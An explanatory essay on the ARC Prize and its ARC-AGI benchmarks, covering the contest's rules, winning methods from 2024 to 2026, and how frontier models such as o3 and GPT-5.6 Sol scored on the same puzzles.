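# Are incentive prizes like the ARC Prize an effective way to drive progress toward AGI?

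## What the ARC Prize is and why its founders thought a prize would help

The ARC Prize is an annual public AI contest that offers money for open-source programs that solve a family of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. Most people find the puzzles easy, but AI systems scored badly on them for years. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, and François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and the creator of the deep learning library Keras, launched the contest on 11 June 2024 with Greg Kamradt and Bryan Landers. A nonprofit foundation of the same name now runs it. The contest is an inducement prize, which means the sponsor promises money in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal. This differs from a grant, which pays for planned work, and an award, which honours past work.

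The goal behind the puzzles is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many people in the industry define AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, a definition that ARC Prize labelled "Consensus but wrong" on its website in 2024. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet had treated intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. The current definition of AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, a program that needs millions of practice games to play superb chess is highly skilled but perhaps has very little intelligence.

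### The puzzles

Chollet published the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task consists of a few demonstration pairs, usually three, and a test input. Each pair is an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the input into the output.

An invented example on four-by-four grids shows how a task works. In the first demonstration, the input is black except for a red cell at the top of the second column, and in the output the red cell is at the bottom of that column. Coloured cells could be moving down three rows, or falling until something stops them. In the second demonstration, a blue cell starts at the top of the third column, with a grey cell two rows below it. In the output, the grey cell hasn't moved and the blue cell has moved down one row, to just above the grey one. So coloured cells fall until something stops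 them, and grey cells don't fall. The test input has a green cell at the top of the first column, a yellow cell at the top of the fourth, and a grey cell at the bottom of the fourth. The solver must draw the whole output, with green at the bottom of its column, yellow in the third row, and grey where it was. Every cell has to be right, and the solver gets two attempts.

Real tasks use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes them as requiring no language and no facts about the world, only notions that children have by about age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each task is meant to have its own rule, so nobody can prepare for it. The designers published 800 of the 1,000 tasks. They keep 100 in a private set for contest scores, and another 100 in a semi-private set for testing commercial models,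 whose owners could in principle see the questions. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. One task involves cropping the grid to a framed area, rescaling the coloured objects and fitting each into the hole of matching shape. In other tasks, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or the rule changes with some feature of the surroundings. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2026). People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation has published two different averages, 2.7 minutes and 5 minutes.

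ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, makes a larger change by replacing the static puzzles with turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. Players must work out the controls, the rules and how to win for themselves. They have a handful of keys, an undo and a click, and each game has at least six levels that build on one another. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. A system can compute for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score, but it loses points for blind trial and error.

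### Four years of slow progress

Chollet held the first ARC-AGI contest in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The prize money was $20,000, and 913 teams entered. The winner, under the name icecuber, solved 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search. This kind of program takes a list of simple grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring, and tries chains of them until one turns every demonstration input into its output. It then applies that chain to the test input. The method involves no learning, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With 100 operations, there are a million possible chains of three steps and 100 million of four.

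A later analysis of all the 2020 entries found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, and that practically all the successful entries were variants of brute-force search. The gap between 20% and 49% probably arose because each team chose its own operations and search order, so different entries solved different puzzles. A program that combined all the entries could score at most 49%, because it would still have to choose two answers per test grid from many candidates without knowing which entry to trust. But Chollet and colleagues accept that nearly half of the private tasks may be solvable by exhaustive search and so carry little information about general intelligence. A rise from 20% to 40% on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore come from better search alone.

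ARC-AGI-2 was partly meant to fix this fault, and it did. Icecuber's program scores 17% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's.

Lab42, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Davos, hosted two further contests called ARCathons, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. By early 2024 the best score on the private set was only 33%.

### The founders' case

Knoop and Chollet treated those thirteen points in four years as their main evidence. Over roughly the same period, companies had scaled up large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, by a factor of more than 10,000, with hardly any effect on ARC-AGI scores. Chollet explained this on launch day to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. He described an LLM as a huge store of patterns and small programs. In his account, training on more data enlarges the store, so the LLM can fetch the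 right program for more kinds of problem. But it still can't put together a new program for a problem unlike those it has seen, and so, Chollet said of scaling, "you are not increasing the intelligence of the system one bit."

If scaling had stalled on novel tasks, someone needed to try another approach, and the founders thought the field had become bad at that. Knoop pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and part of Google's Gemini paper contained no technical details, even though all these models were built on the transformer, an architecture that had been openly published. Chollet accused OpenAI of setting back progress toward AGI by perhaps five to ten years, both by ending the custom of publishing frontier research and by drawing nearly all talent and money into LLMs. He favored a hybrid approach that searches through possible programs, using a neural network to suggest where to look.

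The founders offered money to draw attention to the benchmark. Chollet observed that researchers flock to a benchmark after one group makes a breakthrough on it, because they then have a score to beat. ARC-AGI had not had such a breakthrough, and Knoop found that very few people in his own network knew it existed. A large prize could attract researchers instead. Knoop, who put $1 million of his own into the pool, did not claim that this was a fair price for AGI. In a post the day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) argued that a "small" sum could have a large effect if it made more researchers aware of the problem. The founders also hoped to reach outsiders, writing in their launch notice on the forum Hacker News, *ARC Prize* (2024), that "the solution is likely to come from an outsider!"

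The argument is mostly coherent, but two parts of it are in tension. If hardly anyone knew about ARC-AGI, and no earlier contest had offered more than $100,000, then slow progress could reflect neglect as easily as a limit of the technology. Chollet told Patel that the big laboratories had tried the test, got bad results and published nothing. If so, neglect is a less likely explanation, but outsiders can hardly check his claim.

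The founders also expected a big enough reward to expose any shortcut that beats the test, and Knoop argued that each month without a winner would strengthen the case that progress had stalled. After the first contest, Chollet and colleagues called the unclaimed Grand Prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist." More accurately, no solution had appeared that could run on the contest's hardware and whose owners were willing to publish it.

 

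Within weeks OpenAI's model o3 passed 85% on the semi-private tasks, at a cost far above the contest's limits.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Entrants submit their programs to Kaggle, which runs them on the hidden tasks. In 2024 each program had 12 hours on a single P100, an older graphics processor (GPU), or about seven minutes per task. ARC Prize defended the cap by citing Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency, under which a program that tries everything on unlimited hardware does not show intelligence. The cap also helped control Kaggle's costs. The organisers had raised it from five hours on a weaker GPU because the best program of 2023 used all of that time.

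Programs run without internet access, so they cannot call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. The organisers say they set this rule to reduce cheating and contamination of the hidden tasks.

A team must release its code and methods for anyone to use before it can collect any money. The founders set this rule because the large laboratories had become less open about their research. The rule also shapes the prize's annual schedule, since Knoop wanted each year's entrants to start from the best published work of the year before. If a company beats the test in private, the prize stays open until someone reproduces the result in public.

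The Grand Prize required a score of 85%. Knoop admitted that this number was "somewhat arbitrary". At launch the organisers presented it as the average human score on the public evaluation tasks, but they then corrected this because the published studies had tested people on the easier training tasks. They had considered requiring 95% to 100%, but chose 85% because they thought it was high enough to call the test solved while allowing for flaws in it.

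| Year | Test | Hardware | Grand Prize | Total purse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | One P100 | $600,000 for 85% | $1.1 million |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4s | $700,000 for 85% | $1 million |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Kaggle GPUs other than the RTX Pro 6000 | $275,000 for the best write-up, plus a $150,000 bonus for 85% | $700,000 of a total of $2 million |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | RTX Pro 6000, two T4s or one P100 | $700,000 for 100% | $850,000 of a total of $2 million |

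### The winner who won nothing, and two redesigns

In the prize's first year, the requirement to publish failed to get the top-scoring team to share its code. MindsAI, led by Jack Cole, had held the 33% record and scored highest in 2024 with 55.5%, but it kept its code private and so received nothing. The first prize of $25,000 went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%. In its results post, ARC Prize (2024) conceded that its incentives were "not quite compatible" with well-funded startups, at least seven of which had taken up the problem. With the Grand Prize out of reach, a leading team could earn $25,000 by giving away a method that investors might value at far more.

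For 2025, the ARC Prize rules required teams to publish their solutions before learning their official score on the private set, so they could no longer wait for the final ranking to decide whether to share. MindsAI's refusal to share had prompted the change. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the team entered again, published its code and came third, though this is a single case.

The organisers fixed a second leak at the same time. Over four contests, entrants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and each score revealed a little about the tasks. From 2025, the live leaderboard used the semi-private set, and the organisers used the private set only once, at the end. Entrants also got four L4 GPUs, worth about $50 of computing per submission.

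In 2026 the foundation split the contest for programs into two tracks, one for each of the newer tests. The prize for papers, which it had offered every year since 2024, became a third track. The *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* keeps the classic form, with $700,000 for the first eligible program to score 100%. It uses much stronger hardware than before, the RTX Pro 6000, which can run an open model with 120 billion parameters, though slowly, according to ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle*. The track also has two milestone prizes of $37,500 each, at the end of June and the end of September, for the best programs published by those dates. Under the older rules, good ideas became available to everyone only after the contest had closed. Now rivals could build on them while it was still running, and when ARC Prize announced the June winners, it encouraged newcomers to copy one of the winning programs and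 improve it.

The ARC-AGI-2 track moved away from the all-or-nothing prize. Because 2026 was the test's last year on Kaggle, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* guaranteed $425,000 in its March terms to the top entry if it met conditions such as open code and an interview. By June, ARC Prize had spread the money more widely, with $275,000 split among the eight best scores and another $275,000, still called the Grand Prize, for the write-up that judges rated highest. Only the $150,000 bonus still depended on reaching 85%. After the results of 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had reached 85% and shared the bonus, while the ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize went unclaimed.

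Since the contest's first days, critics have argued that the offline rule and hardware limits shut out the strongest AI systems, so the contest can't show what AI can do. They have also argued that ARC-AGI is a toy problem with no link to practical value, and that entrants win by tuning their programs to a single test.

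## What entrants built and whether the ideas were new

If winners merely tune their programs to one test, their methods should solve ARC puzzles and little else. We can check this by asking whether each method was new, whether the prize prompted it, and whether it worked on anything besides coloured grids. The winners mostly recombined known ideas, and few tested their methods on other problems. But the contest made public some methods that later entrants improved, and two pieces of work from 2026 also did well on problems outside ARC.

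### Training on the test puzzle

In test-time training, a program adjusts a neural network's weights on the demonstrations of each puzzle before the network tries to solve it. Normally, a network stops learning before anyone uses it. The ARChitects won the 2024 contest with this method, scoring 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), by two entrants in the 2026 contest, outlines the method.

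The ARChitects fine-tuned a language model to output grids as text. For each hidden puzzle, their program trained it further on that puzzle's demonstrations. Two or three demonstrations are very little to learn from, but a program can create more by altering them. In the falling-cells example above, turning every grid by 90 degrees gives a valid new puzzle in which cells slide sideways until something stops them. Swapping grey for pink in every grid gives another, in which pink cells block the way. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who published a similar method in 2024, also hid one demonstration at a time and trained the model to predict its output from the others, as it must do in the test.

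The retrained model gives a probability for each colour a cell could have. The ARChitects' program explored alternatives to the most likely colour, because always choosing that colour could let one early mistake ruin the grid. If the model gives 70% and 30% to two options for one cell, and then 80% and 20% to two options for another, the four possible grids have probabilities of 56%, 14%, 24% and 6%. With a 10% cut-off, the program drops the 6% grid and keeps the other three.

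To choose among the surviving candidates, the program rotated or reflected the whole puzzle along with each candidate answer, and had the model score the candidate again in each view. A correct answer should look plausible in every view, so the program took the geometric mean of the probabilities, which a single very low value reduces sharply. A grid with probabilities of 50% and 2% in two views has a geometric mean of 10%, so it ranks below a grid with 30% in both.

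Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI were already using test-time training on ARC puzzles in 2023, the year before the ARC Prize began, so the approach did not originate with the prize. But unlike MindsAI, the ARChitects published their 2024 code, and the next year's winner built directly on it. In this case, the publication rule worked as the founders had hoped. The method also has some use beyond ARC. Akyürek and colleagues used it to raise a model's accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems.

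Other researchers in 2024 got further by combining test-time training with program synthesis, two methods that make different mistakes. A model that predicts the output grid directly works well when the rule is hard to state exactly, such as completing an irregular pattern, but it can get a cell wrong in a long calculation, and nothing in the finished grid reveals the error. A program handles counting and long chains of steps exactly, and anyone can test it by running it on the demonstrations. The BARC project trained a model of each kind on the same generated puzzles and found that they solved different ones. The contest allows two attempts per grid, so an entrant can use one for each method.

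A wrong program can still pass the check, though. If the falling-cells puzzle had only its first demonstration, a program that moved every coloured cell down three rows would pass.

### Millions of practice puzzles

NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won in 2025 with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. It kept the ARChitects' design and put most of its effort into training data. According to NVIDIA, models that reason at length could not run within Kaggle's time limit, so the team did the reasoning before the contest. It used several open-weight models, which anyone can download, to generate new puzzles in stages. Then it trained a smaller model, with at most 4 billion parameters, on 3.26 million examples. During the contest, that model only had to adapt to each puzzle and produce the answer.

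NVARC fits the critics' description better than any other winner. Other groups, including BARC, had already generated ARC puzzles, and NVARC's main advance was to do it on a larger scale. The millions of puzzles it generated are also of little use for other kinds of tasks.

This approach also showed signs of reaching its limits. Nguyen and Trinh continued training NVARC's model on 1,920 real ARC tasks, which raised its average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 synthetic tasks from 12,000 rules, checking that each rule behaved differently from the others and that a dozen simple shortcuts failed on each task. Training on these tasks as well gave no further improvement.

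The ARChitects came second in 2025, with 16.53%. They report switching to LLaDA-8B, an open model that starts from an answer full of blanks and fills them in, whereas most language models write from left to right. They changed how it represents positions so that it could handle two dimensions, and let it revise its own guesses. Their design was more original than the first-place team's, but that team had better training data and scored more than seven points higher. The ARChitects won a score prize of $10,000, and the first-place team won $25,000.

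In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85% on this kind of puzzle, though they thought matching human efficiency still required new ideas. By their account, then, a team could win the Grand Prize for accuracy without a scientific breakthrough.

### The tiny networks

The organisers also award prizes for papers, which can reward an original idea whatever its score. The top paper prize in 2025 was $50,000, twice the first prize for scores. It went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with only 7 million parameters that reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

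TRM works on three sets of numbers. The first, x, encodes the question. The second, y, encodes the current answer, and the third, z, serves as a scratchpad. One round of improvement has two steps:

1. The network computes a new z from x, y and the old z, and repeats this n times.
2. The same network computes a new y from the old y and the latest z.

The program runs up to 16 such rounds, each starting from the y and z that the last one produced. During training, it compares y with the correct answer after every round, so the network learns to improve a draft at any stage. A tiny network can do only a little computation in one pass, but running it many times allows longer calculations without adding parameters.

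TRM builds on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which used two networks, one updating often and the other rarely, by analogy with fast and slow processes in the brain. In August 2025 ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an ablation study that removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Replacing the two networks with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference to the score. The outer loop, which fed each answer back in for another round, mattered much more. TRM came out two months later with the loop but without the hierarchy. The foundation's testing may therefore have helped this line of work as much as its money did.

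Later results raise doubts about how much even the loop matters. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, fairly ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. Like TRM, it trained on the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. This is test-time training again, and it could explain much of what these networks achieve. More training also helps. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports about 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks after doubling TRM's training time and adding puzzles.

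CompressARC, which won the $5,000 third prize for papers, is probably the most unusual of these systems. For each puzzle, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's program trains a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the demonstrations, on the theory that a short description has to capture the rule. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. That matches icecuber's 2020 score without using a hand-written list of grid operations, though the two scores are on different tasks.

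It is less clear whether these ideas work beyond puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau's other tests of TRM used Sudoku and mazes, which are also grids with one exact answer. Another idea from 2025, treating ARC's grids as images, drew academic interest outside the contest. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) received an honourable mention from the ARC Prize and then appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, but that doesn't establish that its method is useful for other tasks.

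### The 2026 winners

In 2026 the top score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, set the new top score, and three other teams passed 85%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* attributes the year's gains in general terms to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Chen received roughly $450,000 across the score and paper prizes and, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

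Nguyen and Trinh describe in detail what entrants could do within the limits. Their program had 12 hours on four L4 GPUs to solve 240 tasks containing about 340 test grids. On that hardware, Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, produces about 490 tokens (word fragments) per second, or 21 million in 12 hours. That allows 62,000 tokens per grid, enough for one long attempt but not two. So for the second answer, they had the model write a short Python program and checked it on the demonstrations.

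Nguyen and Trinh's best result, 56.67% on the semi-private set, came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, because each layer contains 512 small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. All the experts still take up memory, so they cut the number to 296 per layer, partly by deleting those rarely used on ARC puzzles. This left room to work on more grids at once. Running a large model on cheap hardware is useful for many purposes, but deleting experts based on ARC puzzles may well make the model worse at everything else.

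Nicky Case and Nora Danger built AlexNot, which uses no neural network and instead searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, they describe it as a deliberately minimal experiment. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. How much AlexNot added is uncertain, since NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs and its score varied by about two points from run to run. A version of AlexNot also rediscovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy data, which matters more to the charge of narrow tuning than its puzzle scores do.

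Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, well short of the perfect score that the Grand Prize required. ARC Prize described the team's earlier system, the Duck, when it won the June milestone. The Duck runs an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that plays each game by writing Python code. It stores the game's state in variables, runs some code, makes a move and examines the result. The model can look at the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on one region. When its memory fills up, the program deletes the oldest messages.

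*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the winning paper of 2026, takes the opposite approach to memory and deletes nothing. While an AI coding agent plays, the software writes every board, plan and move to a log file. The agent can search this file with code, for example to find every move that changed the score. In one game, the agent wrote a simulation of the rules, replayed all its past moves through it, and corrected a rule when the predicted boards did not match the recorded ones. Across three commercial models, the log raised scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by an average of 18 percentage points.

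Fox and colleagues also tested the log outside the contest on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a single run can take more than 10,000 moves. With the log, scores were up to 2.2 times those of the same agent without it. NetHack is still a game, but it is very different from ARC-AGI-3, and players usually know its conventions in advance. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later study by other researchers of how agents store what they learn, uses the same loop unchanged.

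Letting a model write code does not guarantee a good score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that can also write a model of each game, which the software checks as the agent plays. Its developers merged the tool for running code with the tool for making moves, so that the agent could plan and play a whole path at once. The score on hidden games rose only from 5.14% to 5.65%.

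### How much attention the prize attracted

The founders' first aim was to get more people working on the problem. The 2024 contest offered 55 times the prize money of Chollet's 2020 contest and drew 57% more teams, 1,430 compared with 913. The 2025 contest drew only slightly more, 1,455. The startups that changed their plans in 2024 to work on ARC-AGI may matter more than the several hundred extra Kaggle teams.

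In 2026, Faisal reports, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions, more than six times the 15,154 of the year before. The total purse had doubled to $2 million, but there were other reasons for the jump. The figure covers two competitions, so it may count some teams twice, and AI coding agents had probably made it much easier to put together an entry. Papers rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026. (Faisal's article assigns the 90 to 2024.)

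Some people took part in several rounds. Tufa Labs had also won a 30-day trial contest for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, with a score of 12.58%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists Jack Cole as the team's adviser, so a year after MindsAI gave up its prize, he was helping with a winning entry whose code is public.

### Progress that came from outside the contest

Much of the rise in scores came from models that companies built for other purposes. When the ARC Prize Foundation ran the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a time limit, it scored 42.36%, compared with 28.96% for NVARC's released model. Nguyen and Trinh first got 26.81% from Qwen3.8-27B under the contest's limits and eventually reached 44.03%, mostly by changing how they ran it. Their changes let the model do in 12 hours about what it could already do with unlimited time.

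The June results on ARC-AGI-3 support the same conclusion. Tufa Labs credited its gains to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-built tools made the Duck worse. The second- and third-place teams both used Google's Gemma-4-31B in a template that ARC Prize had built around OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The third-place team had added components for comparing possible moves, but got its best result with all of them switched off.

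The contest's best-documented winners all started from an LLM, which is awkward for the founders' original case because Chollet had complained that LLMs were absorbing the field's talent and money. However, the winners added the kind of adaptation and search that he thought LLMs lacked.

Better base models explain the change from year to year more easily than the differences within a year. Every team in 2026 could download the same open-weight models, but Chen scored nearly 35 points more on ARC-AGI-2 than Nguyen and Trinh did, though their scores came from different sets of hidden tasks. One result from 2026 also suggests that methods improved even without a large base model. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, higher than NVARC's winning system scored a year earlier.

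## How frontier models did on the same tests

The contest's rules kept out the strongest commercial models, but researchers could run them on ARC puzzles outside the contest. About a week after the June 2024 launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, announced a score of 50% using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The founders had just argued that LLMs were stuck on ARC-AGI, where the best program of any kind had solved about a third of the puzzles.

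### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, asked GPT-4o to write Python programs for each puzzle and tested them on the puzzle's demonstrations. GPT-4o was bad at reading grids from images, so he also gave it text versions, along with worked examples of careful reasoning. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's software picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o what each one got wrong, and collected about 3,000 repaired versions. It then chose the answer by a vote among the programs that reproduced every demonstration.

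In the falling-cells puzzle, for example, a first program might drop every coloured cell to the bottom row. It would pass the first demonstration but fail the second, where the blue cell should stop above the grey one. GPT-4o could then add a check for obstacles after being shown how the program's output differed from the correct answer. Such repairs raised the score from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that without them he would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle.

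The 50% score came from a sample of 100 public tasks, with three guesses per grid. ARC Prize later listed the method at 42% on all 400 public tasks and 43% on the semi-private tasks. The method could not compete for the prize because it relied on a closed model over the internet and used more than 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier programs.

Greenblatt concluded that progress had not stalled and that scale would solve ARC-AGI as it had solved other benchmarks. A search through 8,000 random Python programs would solve practically no puzzles, so GPT-4o must have been getting close to the right rule from the demonstrations alone. Greenblatt considered this a weak kind of learning, whereas Chollet had said that LLMs learn nothing while they run. Greenblatt also thought the computing limits made the prize worse, because a method that costs ten times as much as a human worker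 today will probably cost far less in a few years, so excluding expensive methods delays warning of what AI can do.

Chollet and colleagues replied that any search scores higher with more computing, so a score means little unless readers know how much computing it used. They estimated that Greenblatt's approach would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. Greenblatt's own trend gives a similar number. His score rose about three points each time he doubled the number of programs. Going from 8,000 programs to 100 million takes nearly 14 doublings, which would add about 42 points to his 43%, for a total of about 85%.

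Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, replied in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). She pointed out that the first announcement had compared a score on public tasks with a record set on private ones. She worried more that the method might involve no abstraction. Good human chess players examine few moves because they understand the position, while chess computers rely on examining huge numbers. Mitchell had similar doubts about MindsAI, whose recent gains she attributed largely to extra computing.

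GPT-4o scored only 5% on the semi-private tasks when prompted directly, so most of Greenblatt's 43% depended on the search and checking. Chollet himself had proposed that kind of hybrid. The result is good evidence against his claim that LLMs can't help with unfamiliar puzzles, but weaker evidence that larger LLMs would have solved them on their own.

### A thousand times more computing

In 2024, ARC Prize also ran an open leaderboard, where an entry could use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, while a Kaggle entry got about $10 worth of computing. The top open entry, by Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6%, and the ARChitects scored 53.5% on Kaggle. If Kaggle's limits were holding entrants back, the gap should have been much larger. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that better algorithms mattered a great deal and that massive computing might not be necessary.

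The near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Berman's score is for the semi-private tasks and the ARChitects' for the private ones, and Chollet and colleagues suspected that the two sets differed in difficulty. The open leaderboard also loosened the limit on computing and dropped the ban on closed models at the same time, so nobody could separate their effects. The near-tie ended in December 2024, when o3 scored 75.7% within the same $10,000 limit, 22 points more than Berman's entry.

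### The o3 results

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of thought before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks with six attempts per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts per task and 172 times as much compute. The higher score was above the 85% that the Grand Prize required. ARC Prize's latest estimate of the cost is $26 per task for the first run and $4,560 for the second. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

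Chollet, who wrote the post, called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He didn't consider it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also didn't think it proved him wrong about scaling, because he believed no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to these scores. OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 works, but he guessed that it searches through many possible chains of thought while another model judges which are promising. On this reading, the founders were right that the field needed something besides bigger models, but a large, closed laboratory supplied it six months after the launch, without their money.

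The prize may still have influenced OpenAI. Several large companies started internal work on ARC-AGI during 2024, and OpenAI invited ARC Prize to present the o3 scores at its launch event. There is no good evidence on whether the prize changed how OpenAI built o3.

OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. Those tasks are meant for training, and contest entrants use them too. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so it couldn't tell how much of the score came from the training.

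The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The first publicly available o3 thus scored about the same as the code that the ARChitects had given away five months earlier. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model from the earlier o3, tuned for chat, with less computing available per question and no direct training on ARC tasks. Any of these changes could explain the drop.

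### The price of a score on ARC-AGI-2

By late 2025, commercial models also led on ARC-AGI-2, but by a smaller margin at similar prices. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task, while NVARC's winning contest entry scored 24% at $0.20. The startup Poetiq raised Gemini's score to 54%, at $31 per task, by having the model write code for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors, much as Greenblatt had done.

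A year later, Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.67% under the contest's limits. If their hardware cost the same as in 2025, about $50 for a run of 240 tasks, they spent roughly $0.20 per task, around 150 times less than Poetiq. Greenblatt's argument about early warning fits this case well, since an expensive result in 2025 was a good guide to what cheap, open systems would do in 2026. The limits pushed entrants to cut costs but also made the contest a poor forecast of what AI could soon do.

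### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 made models' scores harder to interpret because they also depend on the harness, the software a model needs to receive observations, store notes and carry out moves in a game. The scoring rule magnifies small differences in play. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline, roughly the median number of moves among people who finished the level, by the number the AI used, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A harness that halves the number of wasted moves can therefore add tens of points even if the model completes no extra levels.

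When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of four frontier models. The foundation had decided to test models with as little surrounding software, or "harness", as possible. To explain why, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores with a hand-built harness mostly measure how well its designers understood the games they had seen.

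OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed a problem with the minimal approach. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest entries once the record passed 175,000 characters.

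OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%, so 100% is well above typical human play.

Chollet accepted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general-purpose settings fair if they were available to all users and had not been developed for the test, but he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. The headline comparison was also uneven because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the easier public games. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% had quadrupled the record, which suggests that it came from the hidden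 ones.

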